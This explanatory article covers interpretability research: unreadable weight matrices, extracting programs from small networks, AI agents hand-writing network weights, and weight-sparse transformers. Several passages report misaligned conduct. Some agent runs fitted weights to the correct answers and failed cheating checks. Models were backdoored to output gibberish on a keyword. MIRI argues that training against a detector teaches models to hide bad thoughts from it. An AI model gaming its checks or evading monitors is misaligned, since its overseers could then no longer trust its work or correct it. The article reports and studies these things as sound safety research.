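# Readable alternatives to large neural network matrices, and whether they could make advanced AI controllable in time

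## What it means for a neural network to be unreadable

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers. The language models behind chatbots and AI agents are neural networks of one particular design, the transformer, and the larger ones contain hundreds of billions of these numbers. A training procedure finds the numbers, whereas ordinary software consists of instructions that one programmer wrote and another can check. Anyone who opens a language model's file sees a very long table of decimals without names or comments. In late 2025 Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a site where the AI company publishes studies of how its models work, still said of such models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers disagree sharply about whether the same abilities could take a form that people can follow, and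 whether such a form would help people control very capable systems.

### From text to prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, and replaces it with a list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The stream is a few hundred numbers long in a small model and can be tens of thousands long in a large one. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

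A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply a list of numbers by a matrix, you take weighted sums. Each number in the output is the sum of all the input numbers, each multiplied by its own entry in the table. In a neural network, these entries are called weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations, which change with each input.

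The simplest transformer has no layers. It embeds a token and then unembeds it, so it can only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Everything beyond that comes from the layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text by reading from one token's stream and writing to another's. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, and passes every number in that list through a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second matrix then shrinks the list to its old length, and the MLP adds the result to the stream. The units in the longer list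 are the neurons, and each has one activation per token.

Without the nonlinear step, the two matrices of the MLP could be multiplied into one, and the neurons between them would add nothing.

Training starts from random weights. The training program runs text through the network and measures its error, which is larger the less probability the network gave to the token that came next. It then calculates how a tiny change to each weight would have altered this error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this a great many times on more text. Developers choose the design, the data and the measure of error, but not the weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms the weights implement.

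### Why the entries need not mean anything

Size alone would make billions of numbers hard to read. But there is a second difficulty, and it already appears with eight.

Suppose a bakery sells cakes and loaves. Matrix A turns an order into ingredients. A cake takes 2 units of flour and 3 of sugar, and a loaf takes 5 of flour and 1 of sugar. Matrix B turns ingredients into a price and a weight. Flour costs 1 coin per unit, sugar costs 2, and a unit of either weighs 1. For one cake, A gives 2 units of flour and 3 of sugar, and B turns these into a price of 8 coins and a weight of 5. Every entry in both matrices has a plain meaning.

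Now take an invertible matrix R, that is, one whose effect another matrix can exactly undo. Let R have the rows (2, −3) and (−1, 2). Its inverse, R⁻¹, has the rows (2, 3) and (1, 2). Put R between the two steps, followed at once by R⁻¹, and nothing changes, because the two cancel. Then merge R into the first matrix and R⁻¹ into the second:

B(Ax) = B(R⁻¹R)Ax = (BR⁻¹)(RA)x

| Row | Original entries | Entries after merging |
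|---|---|---|
| First matrix, row 1 | 2, 5 (flour in a cake, flour in a loaf) | −5, 7 |
| First matrix, row 2 | 3, 1 (sugar in a cake, sugar in a loaf) | 4, −3 |
| Second matrix, row 1 | 1, 2 (price of flour, price of sugar) | 4, 7 |
| Second matrix, row 2 | 1, 1 (weight of flour, weight of sugar) | 3, 5 |

For one cake, the new first matrix gives −5 and 4. The new second matrix turns these into 4 × (−5) + 7 × 4 = 8 coins and 3 × (−5) + 5 × 4 = 5 units of weight, the same as before. The results also match for every other order. But no ingredient can have a quantity of −5, and the entries no longer stand for flour or sugar. There are infinitely many choices of R, and nobody could tell from the bakery's prices and weights which one had been used.

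This freedom exists because both steps are linear, meaning they only multiply and add. A nonlinear step in the middle removes most of it. If the bakery set negative numbers to zero between the two matrices, the original pair would still price a cake correctly, since 2 and 3 are both positive. But in the merged version, −5 would become 0, and the second matrix would give 28 coins and a weight of 20. With this nonlinear step, the only changes that are always harmless are reordering the slots and multiplying each by a positive number, and neither mixes flour with sugar.

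In a transformer, neurons sit at a nonlinear step, so the computation depends on their particular coordinates. The residual stream has no nonlinear step of its own. Layers read from it and write to it linearly, so in principle one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get the same model with entirely different numbers.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a real model with 200 million weights and a stream of 1,280 numbers. They first replaced one normalisation step with a version that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Then they multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from the stream, and its transpose (which is also its inverse) into every matrix that writes to it. Before the rotation, the model's average prediction error was about 3.02 nats, a unit of information.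 The rotation raised the error very slightly, by much less than the difference between two models trained from different random starting weights.

In practice, the coordinates of the stream are not entirely arbitrary. In the same model, Elhage and colleagues found that between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 positions in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if training picked its coordinates at random. They tentatively attribute this to the optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, because it rescales the adjustment for each stored number separately. Models they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well. The preference for certain coordinates therefore seems to be a by-product of training, so the preferred coordinates need not stand for anything a person would recognise.

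### What there is to read

The bakery's owner could recover the recipes at once by undoing R. A trained network has no earlier, readable version to recover, so researchers have to look for meaningful parts without knowing in advance what they are. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Its basic unit is the feature, a pattern of activations that represents one concept. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one behaviour.

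Neurons are the obvious units to examine first, because the nonlinear step fixes their coordinates. However, Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers who examined single neurons found many of them to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. According to *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, this overlap reduces accuracy only slightly as long as each feature is rarely active. If the hypothesis is right, it also limits how much the choice of R can help with the residual stream, because when 1,280 numbers represent more than 1,280 features, no change of coordinates can give each feature its own coordinate. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits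 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons do as well, on one measure, as the features that a popular extraction method produces.

A description can also be readable but wrong. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total was too high. Researchers understood only in retrospect that the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves. The human method would predict the network's correct answers, but it would not be a faithful description, which must match how the model computes as well as what it outputs. The distinction matters most on new inputs, where two procedures that agreed on every tested case can give different answers.

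For this reason the same review sets a practical standard for understanding. By this standard, people understand a network's decision-making when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as changing that behaviour precisely. Meeting the standard usually means breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposal, even if it already sounds right to the person who wrote it.

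### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

The debate's slogan comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that very capable AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky used an early form in a September 2021 online discussion that MIRI later published, complaining of "giant inscrutable vectors of floating-point numbers" (the format in which computers store decimals). The familiar wording appeared in June 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows what goes on inside the matrices, and that attractive graphs of a model's attention do not help determine whether it was planning to kill us.

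Yudkowsky expressed the hope behind the complaint most directly in a March 2023 article for TIME. He wrote that surviving the creation of something much smarter than humans would take precision, preparation and new scientific insight, and probably AI systems not built from "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". Critics have replied that matrices may be the best form available for systems that capable.

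In the 2021 discussion, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro was more optimistic, calling the dominance of large matrix-based networks "a very temporary state of affairs". This was partly because they are wasteful, since the computer processes every weight even though most weights are irrelevant to most inputs. More precise representations might run faster and be easier to control, and their speed could persuade developers to switch. Omohundro also wanted mathematical proof, before anyone deployed a system, that it would stay within set limits.

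Yudkowsky, who made the matrices notorious, does not think that getting rid of them would suffice, although the slogan on its own suggests otherwise. He argued in reply that even if machine learning produced far more legible structures, they would come without comments and would not line up well with the concepts people use. A theorem about such a structure would still be a long way from a guarantee about the outside world.

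### Four conditions

For readable alternatives to neural network matrices to make advanced AI controllable, a readable form has to exist, it has to run fast enough, reading it has to give people control, and all this has to happen in time. A proposal can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

To show that a readable form exists, researchers would have to produce a program, a sparse network or a set of labelled parts that keeps nearly all the abilities of a capable model. They would also have to show that it is faithful by using it to predict what happens on unfamiliar inputs and after deliberate changes to its parts. Explaining a toy network or a single circuit would not be enough. Length also matters, because a perfectly accurate program with a hundred billion unlabelled lines would be no easier to follow than the matrices. Explaining most of a model would also be insufficient if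 the unexplained part produces the behaviour people worry about.

As for speed, Elhage and colleagues thought it likely in 2021 that the most readable way to represent a computation would differ from the most efficient one. Attention is a small example. Each attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head passes information through two thin matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step applied to the content between them. As in the bakery example, only the product of the two matrices has a definite meaning, and it is easier to reason about. But in a model with a stream of 10,000 numbers and heads of width 128, the two thin matrices hold 2.56 million weights and their product holds 100 million, about 39 times as many. Researchers call the ability or speed lost by requiring a model to be readable an interpretability tax. There is no fixed limit on how large the tax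 can be, but a developer might accept a model that costs twice as much to run and would hardly consider one that costs a thousand times as much. One way to avoid the tax is to let people read one form while computers run another, much as programmers read source code and computers run a compiled version. The condition would then be met if somebody could show that the two forms compute the same thing.

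Control is harder to define. Sharkey and colleagues list several uses for interpretability, including monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing its mechanisms and predicting how it will act in new situations. A readable form would provide control if people could use it to reliably find and remove a harmful tendency that the model's outputs did not reveal, and if the repair held as the model became more capable. MIRI raises two doubts. The first is that training a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts partly teaches the model to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. The second is that knowing a medium-strength system is planning something terrible does not tell anyone how to build a stronger system that is not.

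The last condition is timing. The readable form would have to be available for the most capable systems while people can still correct or stop them, so a method that works only on last year's small models does not meet it. Enough developers would also have to use it to keep a less careful competitor from making it irrelevant. In the 2021 discussion at MIRI, Yudkowsky expected that competitor to be between three months and two years behind.

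## The case for replacing networks with programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using a neural network only for learning, as one way to get a readable form. A developer would train the network until it has a skill, extract what it learned as ordinary code, check the code and discard the network. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is the computer scientist who in 2021 called the dominance of large matrices temporary.

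Tegmark and Omohundro argued that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution." Training can improve a network's weights in tiny calculated steps. Nothing comparable works for a Python program, because changing one character usually breaks it and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. After training, however, the network is one of several ways to run a large parallel computation, and they expected ordinary software to do the same job without losing speed.

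They wanted code so that computers could check proofs about it, and they saw two ways to get it. An AI system could write the code directly, as language models already did for small programs in 2023, or another AI system with full access to the trained network could work out what the network does and translate it into code. They worried that an AI able to write everything it knows directly as code might have to be as capable as the systems the code was supposed to make safe. Humans are the only species that can turn its own skills into explicit rules, and even humans do it only fairly well.

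### Extracting Python from a small network

Five months later, Tegmark and a group at MIT tried extraction on very small networks. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which turns a trained network into Python without human help. The networks are recurrent, so they process a list one item at a time and store a few numbers, the hidden state, as memory. One function computes the new hidden state from the old one and the next item, and another computes the output from the hidden state.

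MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It tries larger and larger designs until one gets every test example right, then searches for a smaller one that also does.

The weights of this network still look random because, as in the bakery example, an invertible matrix can scramble the hidden state without changing the outputs. Where the update of the hidden state is linear, MIPS undoes the scrambling by choosing the matrix that makes the weights simplest, with as many zeros and ones as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this clean-up, for example, the program for adding up the last five numbers in a list was full of constants such as 198, 483 and −187. With it, the program stores the last five numbers, moves each along one place when a new one arrives, and adds them.

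The next step turns hidden states into integers or bits. On many of these tasks, the recorded values fall into tight clusters, although the state can in principle take any value. Suppose the clusters are at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, and each value is 0.2 more than 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 or 5, so MIPS replaces the values with those integers. If the number of clusters is a power of two, the clusters may represent combinations of bits instead. MIPS then tries every possible assignment of bit combinations to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

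At this point the network amounts to a lookup table that gives the next stored values for each combination of stored values and input. MIPS then fits a formula to the table, either by linear regression or by searching through short expressions.

For binary addition, the 10,000 hidden states that the team recorded formed four clusters, which two bits can represent. In the program MIPS produced, one bit is the output digit and the other is the carry. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two incoming digits and the previous carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of the three are. This is the method children learn for adding decimal numbers, and MIPS recovered it from a network trained only on examples.

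Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, after leaving out those that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS solved 32, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, failed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 in total when the team asked it to write a program from examples. But MIPS also failed on some very simple tasks, such as reporting the largest number so far. Sometimes noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fit it. In other cases the network had stored a continuous quantity, so MIPS had no integers or bits to find. The second failure is more worrying for scaling the method up, because a large network need not compute in whole numbers.

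### Decompiling transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extended program extraction from recurrent networks to small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations match a transformer's: choosing which earlier positions to read, combining the information found there, and transforming each position separately.

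Their method first translates the whole transformer exactly, provided that linear steps can replace its normalisation steps. Each route that information can take through the layers gets its own variable, and the program describes most of these variables in terms of tokens and positions. This removes the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, the exact translation was 16,201,616 lines long.

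The second stage prunes the parts that make almost no difference to the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining matrices with named operations such as "key equals query". This reduced the 16 million lines to three, which count how often each character has occurred and give the highest score to the most common one. The method also reduced a one-layer transformer trained on the same task, whose exact translation was only 56 lines, to an equivalent program.

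Whether decompilation works depends on what the transformer has learned. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150, reasoning that a general procedure should still work on longer inputs, unlike a patchwork of shortcuts. Decompilation succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where the transformer handled the longer inputs, and on none of the three where it did not. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by strict rules, decompilation succeeded on 9 of the 14 where the transformer handled longer inputs, and on none of the other three.

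Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence that those transformers probably contain no short program to extract. That is a fair scientific reading, but it does not help anyone who wants to discard the network, because a network without a short program inside is the hardest kind to check by other means. They also doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, since its training data are so varied, although it might contain short programs for particular tasks. The standard of success was also loose for the purpose of replacing a network. A program passed if it agreed with the transformer on at least 90 percent of inputs, so someone who swapped one for the other could get a different answer on up to one input in ten.

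### Writing the weights by hand

The alternative to extraction is to write the readable system directly. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks without any training. Earlier researchers had compiled programs into weights mechanically or by hand, mostly to create test cases with a known mechanism. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) added the requirement that people be able to understand every edit.

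In their experiments, an AI agent starts from a Python file that defines a small transformer, by default with three layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The agent must fill in an empty function that sets the weights, without training, fitting or computing the answer outside the network. It makes 30 to 50 attempts, and after each one a fixed script reports the accuracy on 200 examples so that the agent can revise its work. The researchers then test the resulting networks on examples the agent has never seen.

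The researchers also checked for cheating. An AI auditor read every saved version, and the researchers reran the code that wrote the weights on altered data. Weights set by reasoning should not change when the data do. None of the versions by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that they could check failed this test. Of the 1,341 versions by a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 84 failed, and the researchers excluded the run that had fitted its weights to the correct answers.

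Opus 5.5 worked twice on each of 13 algorithmic tasks, including five-digit multiplication, sorting, and rewriting dates in a standard format. All 26 runs reached 100 percent accuracy on the unseen examples. The agent typically had an accurate network within the first tenth of its attempts and spent the rest shrinking it from about 3,400 weights to about 200.

The network for the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others, is a good one to work through. It uses a version of Euclid's algorithm. Any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference, so one can replace the pair (A, B) with the difference and the smaller number without changing the answer. Repeating this eventually leaves the answer next to a zero. Three neurons are enough for one round, if each sets negative numbers to zero. Let one compute A − B, another B − A, and the third simply carry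 A. The first two add up to the difference, and the third minus the first gives the smaller number. For 84 and 36:

| Round | A, B | Neuron for A − B | Neuron for B − A | New A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84, 36 | 48 | 0 | 48, 36 |
| 2 | 48, 36 | 12 | 0 | 12, 36 |
| 3 | 12, 36 | 0 | 24 | 24, 12 |
| 4 | 24, 12 | 12 | 0 | 12, 12 |
| 5 | 12, 12 | 0 | 0 | 0, 12 |
| 6 | 0, 12 | 0 | 12 | 12, 0 |

The answer is 12, and further rounds don't change it. The network repeats its block of three neurons 1,000 times. The pair 999 and 1 needs all 1,000 repetitions because each round subtracts only 1. This is within the limits of the task, which uses three-digit numbers, but Mehta and colleagues warn that the network could fail completely outside those limits.

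The agent also found a more compact version. In each round, it replaces A with its distance from the nearest multiple of 64 × B, does the same with 16 × B, 4 × B and B, and then swaps the two numbers. For 84 and 36, the first two steps change nothing because the nearest multiple is 0. The nearest multiple of 4 × 36 is 144, which leaves 60, and the nearest multiple of 36 to 60 is 72, which leaves 12. Swapping gives 36 and 12, and a second round gives 12 and 0. This version needs 12 rounds, whereas subtracting B once per round took 1,000. Most people would find it harder to follow, though, so a low count of weights is at best a rough guide to readability.

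In one of the language tasks, the network has to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The agent wrote 1,515 word patterns by hand and gave each one a neuron. Attention heads pass the recent text to these neurons. A second attention layer detects an earlier negating word and reverses any positive evidence that follows it, so that "not good" counts as bad, and a final layer adds everything up. Each part has an obvious meaning, but unlike the divisor network, which works because of a theorem, this network works only as often as its list covers the sentence.

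The network that sorts questions by type is similar. It has about 400 keyword patterns in order of priority. A question that begins with "who" asks for a person, one that begins with "where" asks for a place, and "what is" followed by something short asks for a definition. It classified 87.3 percent of unseen questions correctly. Its mistakes come from missing keywords and from classifying questions by the wrong noun. On three of the four language tasks, the networks scored well above what always giving the most common answer would score, but they scored below it on the fourth, recognising paraphrases.

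To test whether the networks were understandable, the researchers asked Opus 5.5 to describe each one in at most 200 words and gave the description to a fresh session, which had to rebuild the network. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks scored 100 percent, and the language ones lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average. The accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because sessions without any description also scored 100 percent on the algorithmic tasks. The size of the networks is better evidence. Those rebuilt from a description had on average 1.74 times as many weights as the original, compared with 2,043 times for those built without one. On the language tasks, the mistakes of networks rebuilt from a description also resembled the original's more closely (a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.51). So 200 words can convey much of how these networks work, at least to another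 copy of the model that wrote them. Mehta and colleagues did not run the same test with people.

The whole project cost about $17,500 at list prices, but most of that paid for models that predict brain activity. The final Opus 5.5 runs on all 17 algorithmic and language tasks cost $449.

Those brain models also show how readable features can expose a false improvement that researchers might miss in an ordinary network. One model was designed to predict a listener's brain responses from the words of a story. Its score suddenly jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, above that of GPT-2 XL, a trained language model. Because every feature had a written meaning, the researchers could see that the new ones encoded only how far into the story a word came. These features matched a flaw at the start and end of each brain scan that had nothing to do with language.

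### Programs in network form

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Alan Turing Institute, examined whether such results show that agents can write neural networks or only that they can write programs and store them as weights. Astra had written a network for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. The researchers gave the weights and the rules of the game to Astra and to Opus 5.5 separately, told them not to run the network, and asked for equivalent Python. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They calculate where the ball will land and move the paddle there. They do not use information about the bricks, because the network does not either.

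Handwritten digits were much harder, since no short rule defines a 9. Astra had to write its network in a single reply, without seeing any images, and averaged 50 percent. A few lines of code that compare each image with the average image of each digit get 82 percent, and a trained network of the same shape gets 97 percent. Mehta and colleagues let their agents look at examples and revise, which Astra could not do, so 50 percent is probably not the limit of the approach.

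*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) compared networks with programs on 20 unpublished puzzle games. Several AI models received each game's source code and had to produce a player for levels they had not seen. When the models could only set the weights of a given network, the best model's players succeeded in 56 percent of attempts. Python programs by the four strongest models succeeded in 97 to 100 percent. When these four could design their own networks, they reached 68 to 90 percent, but 93 percent of the weights in such networks were exactly zero. When Lehmann trained the given network further after a model had set its weights, the first update destroyed most of its ability.

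This isn't a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro, who wanted code in the first place. Lehmann's results suggest that if a program can do the job, it should be written as a program, without weights. Given those results, however, the perfect scores show only that AI agents are good programmers, and it is still an open question whether the skills of a large trained network can be put into a program.

### Can an AI read trained weights?

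That depends on the other way to get code, in which one AI examines another's trained network. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the raw weights of four small game-playing networks, with no tools, and it named the game each time. Goworek and colleagues repeated this with Astra and Opus 5.5, and both were right in 12 out of 12 attempts. With the weights shuffled, they did no better than chance, so they were using information in the weights.

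The information came mostly from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board and a labelled kind of object, such as "agent" or "obstacle". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned these weights into a heatmap with three lines of Python, and the paddle in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man are clearly visible. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on new games. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes from the weights and named the game correctly, but it mostly missed how the game worked. For example, it incorrectly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action.

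Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar limit in Opus 5.5 with networks that classify images. Where Opus could not work something out, it relied on remembered facts about famous datasets. One network had learned CIFAR-10, a public collection of photographs in ten categories. Opus correctly saw that the last layer separated four outputs from the other six, which matches the collection's four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Opus still found the two groups in their new positions but named every category wrong, because it assumed the usual order. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy for one that had learned animal photographs.

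The most relevant test for safety is finding something that a developer does not know is there. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, then asked Astra which of two models was corrupted. Astra was right in all 10 attempts when the model had been corrupted from the start of training. When the corruption came from extra training at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or described the bad behaviour.

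Astra did better when it could use ordinary tools. Takehi and colleagues asked it to improve a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics. It traced a fault that made the model repeat itself endlessly, edited 0.016 percent of the weights, and raised the score on a standard test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra did this by writing Python programs, not by working from the raw numbers alone. This matters for claims that Astra has a mysterious new sense for weights, but it matters less for the extraction proposal, which never required an AI to work without tools. Still, fixing one fault is far short of translating a model into code, and *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, fixing and writing weights, found that AI models still cannot reliably patch language models without damaging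 something else.

The same AI models that turned a hand-written Breakout network into exact Python in a few minutes could recover only fragments of trained networks.

### Known algorithms and new labour

Nearly everything that researchers have extracted or written so far was a procedure people already knew, such as addition with a carry, counting characters, Euclid's algorithm or moving a paddle to where the ball will land. Michaud and colleagues hoped that extraction might one day reveal entirely new algorithms. Mehta and colleagues say that current agents combine familiar principles and do not invent new ones.

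This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the skills worth extracting are those nobody knows how to write down. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves noted that trained translation systems and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. There is a known algorithm for finding greatest common divisors, but not for understanding a paragraph. The readable versions were crude for tasks with no known algorithm, such as those involving sentiment, paraphrase and handwritten digits.

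Supporters can reply that hand-coding used to fail partly because it took too much labour. A human team would need a long time to write and test thousands of rules about language, and would struggle to keep them consistent. Agents do this work cheaply and are improving quickly. In the tests at the Alan Turing Institute, a Breakout network written by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 1, while networks that Astra wrote less than a year later scored between 307 and 550. Better models also wrote better language rules. For sorting questions by type, rules written by the small Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 71.1 percent, and those written by Opus 5.5 reached 87.3 percent. Agents also don't have to write every rule into a network. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes a model that consists entirely of a lookup table, which a language model fills in line by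 line.

The reply has some merit, since nobody has yet published a readable language model of this kind that took more than a few hundred dollars of agent time. But a lack of labour does not seem to be the only obstacle. In the experiments of Mehta and colleagues, accuracy on the language tasks levelled off after about three quarters of the attempts. Their networks apply a few stages of rules, whereas a large trained model builds on its intermediate results through dozens of layers. Nobody yet knows how to write such deep structures without training.

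More labour can also make a network harder to understand. When sessions without a description wrote their own networks for sorting questions, some produced rule lists with 207 million weights, and these could score higher than the original, which had about 400 keyword patterns. Each rule may still have had a plain meaning, but a person would find it far harder to check how the rules worked together.

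## The case for training networks that are readable from the start

Nobody knows how to write by hand the deep structures that training finds, but developers can restrict the search. Before training, they set a rule, such as allowing each neuron only a few connections, and training then searches for the best network that satisfies it. If the rule is well chosen, the trained network is already readable, so nobody has to extract a program from it.

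*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues for setting such rules early because ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, not the use of parts that people would recognise. Training may therefore not have produced the parts that researchers look for afterwards. Equally accurate networks can also work differently inside, so a correct explanation of one may be wrong for another, even if the same developer trained both in the same way.

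Such a rule may reduce a network's abilities too much. The network might also satisfy the rule while doing its important computation somewhere the rule doesn't apply. Both problems have come up in work on two such rules, one that keeps most weights at zero and one that makes predictions depend on a list of named concepts.

### Keeping most weights at zero

In an OpenAI study, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which nearly all weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. In an ordinary, dense network, almost every weight is nonzero, and each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. In a weight-sparse network, a neuron can use only a few positions in the stream. Spreading one concept over many positions would use up scarce connections, so training favors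 keeping it in one place.

Requiring most of a network's weights to be zero also removes much of the freedom that makes ordinary weight matrices unreadable. Rotating a matrix mixes its coordinates, which generally turns zeros into other numbers, so most rotations of a weight-sparse network would break the requirement.

Most of the training procedure stays the same, but after each adjustment, the training program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It calculates adjustments for the zeros too, so a weight can return if its adjustment is large enough. The network starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls gradually during the first half of training.

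Gao and colleagues also set a milder limit on activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero. They gave the network one dense part, a table of which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to understand, and it means the neurons don't have to store these pairs.

The researchers trained the networks on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks to examine them, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. The program gave an on-off switch to every node, meaning a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. It learned which switches to leave on while keeping both the error and the number of active nodes low. Nodes that were off stayed at their average activation over the training data, so they carried no information about the current input. The remaining nodes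 and the connections between them formed the circuit. The usual target was an error of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86 percent.

On average, circuits in the sparse network were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense network that predicted code equally well. The researchers also tried switching off only the circuit. This severely damaged performance on the task, so the network was using the nodes in the circuit.

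### How one circuit closes a quotation mark

Python accepts either double or single quotation marks around text, but the closing mark must match the opening one. After `print("hello`, the network should predict `")`, and after `print('hello`, it should predict `')`. The opening bracket and quotation mark form one token.

The circuit begins with two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of opening mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

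The second step happens in a later attention head. An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can read. It then copies information, called the value, mainly from the tokens whose keys best match the query. In this head the query is always the same positive number, so the keys alone determine which tokens it mainly copies from. The quote detector supplies the key, and the type neuron supplies the value.

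| Token the head can read | Quote detector (key) | Quote type (value) | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | positive | positive | raises the score of `")` |
| `('` | positive | negative | raises the score of `')` |
| other tokens | low | hardly copied | little |

The head therefore copies the type of the opening mark to the current position, which makes the matching closing mark more likely. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

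A second circuit led to a more demanding test. Python lists are enclosed in square brackets and can contain other lists, so the network has to predict whether to close one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head turns this average into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested.

An average is a poor way to count open brackets because it also depends on the length of the input. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Among 50 tokens they give 0.04, which is less than a single open bracket gives among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the network to misclassify long nested lists as flat. They also expected unmatched brackets in an earlier comment to make it classify a flat list as nested. Both kinds of input caused the expected errors. The long lists caused errors in the complete network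 as well as the pruned circuit, and even in dense networks of similar ability. This comes close to the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set, since knowledge of the mechanism predicted mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, but each still took about a day of work. The bracket circuit is much more connected to the rest of the network than the quotation circuit. Its six channels have 283 outside connections, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. In the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could follow the main steps but did not find a perfectly clean division into parts. For harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

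### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is mainly because current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and run little faster when scattered numbers in a block are zero. Better software and training methods could reduce the gap, but the researchers do not expect it ever to close for sparse networks of this kind. They conclude that training a readable frontier model this way is infeasible.

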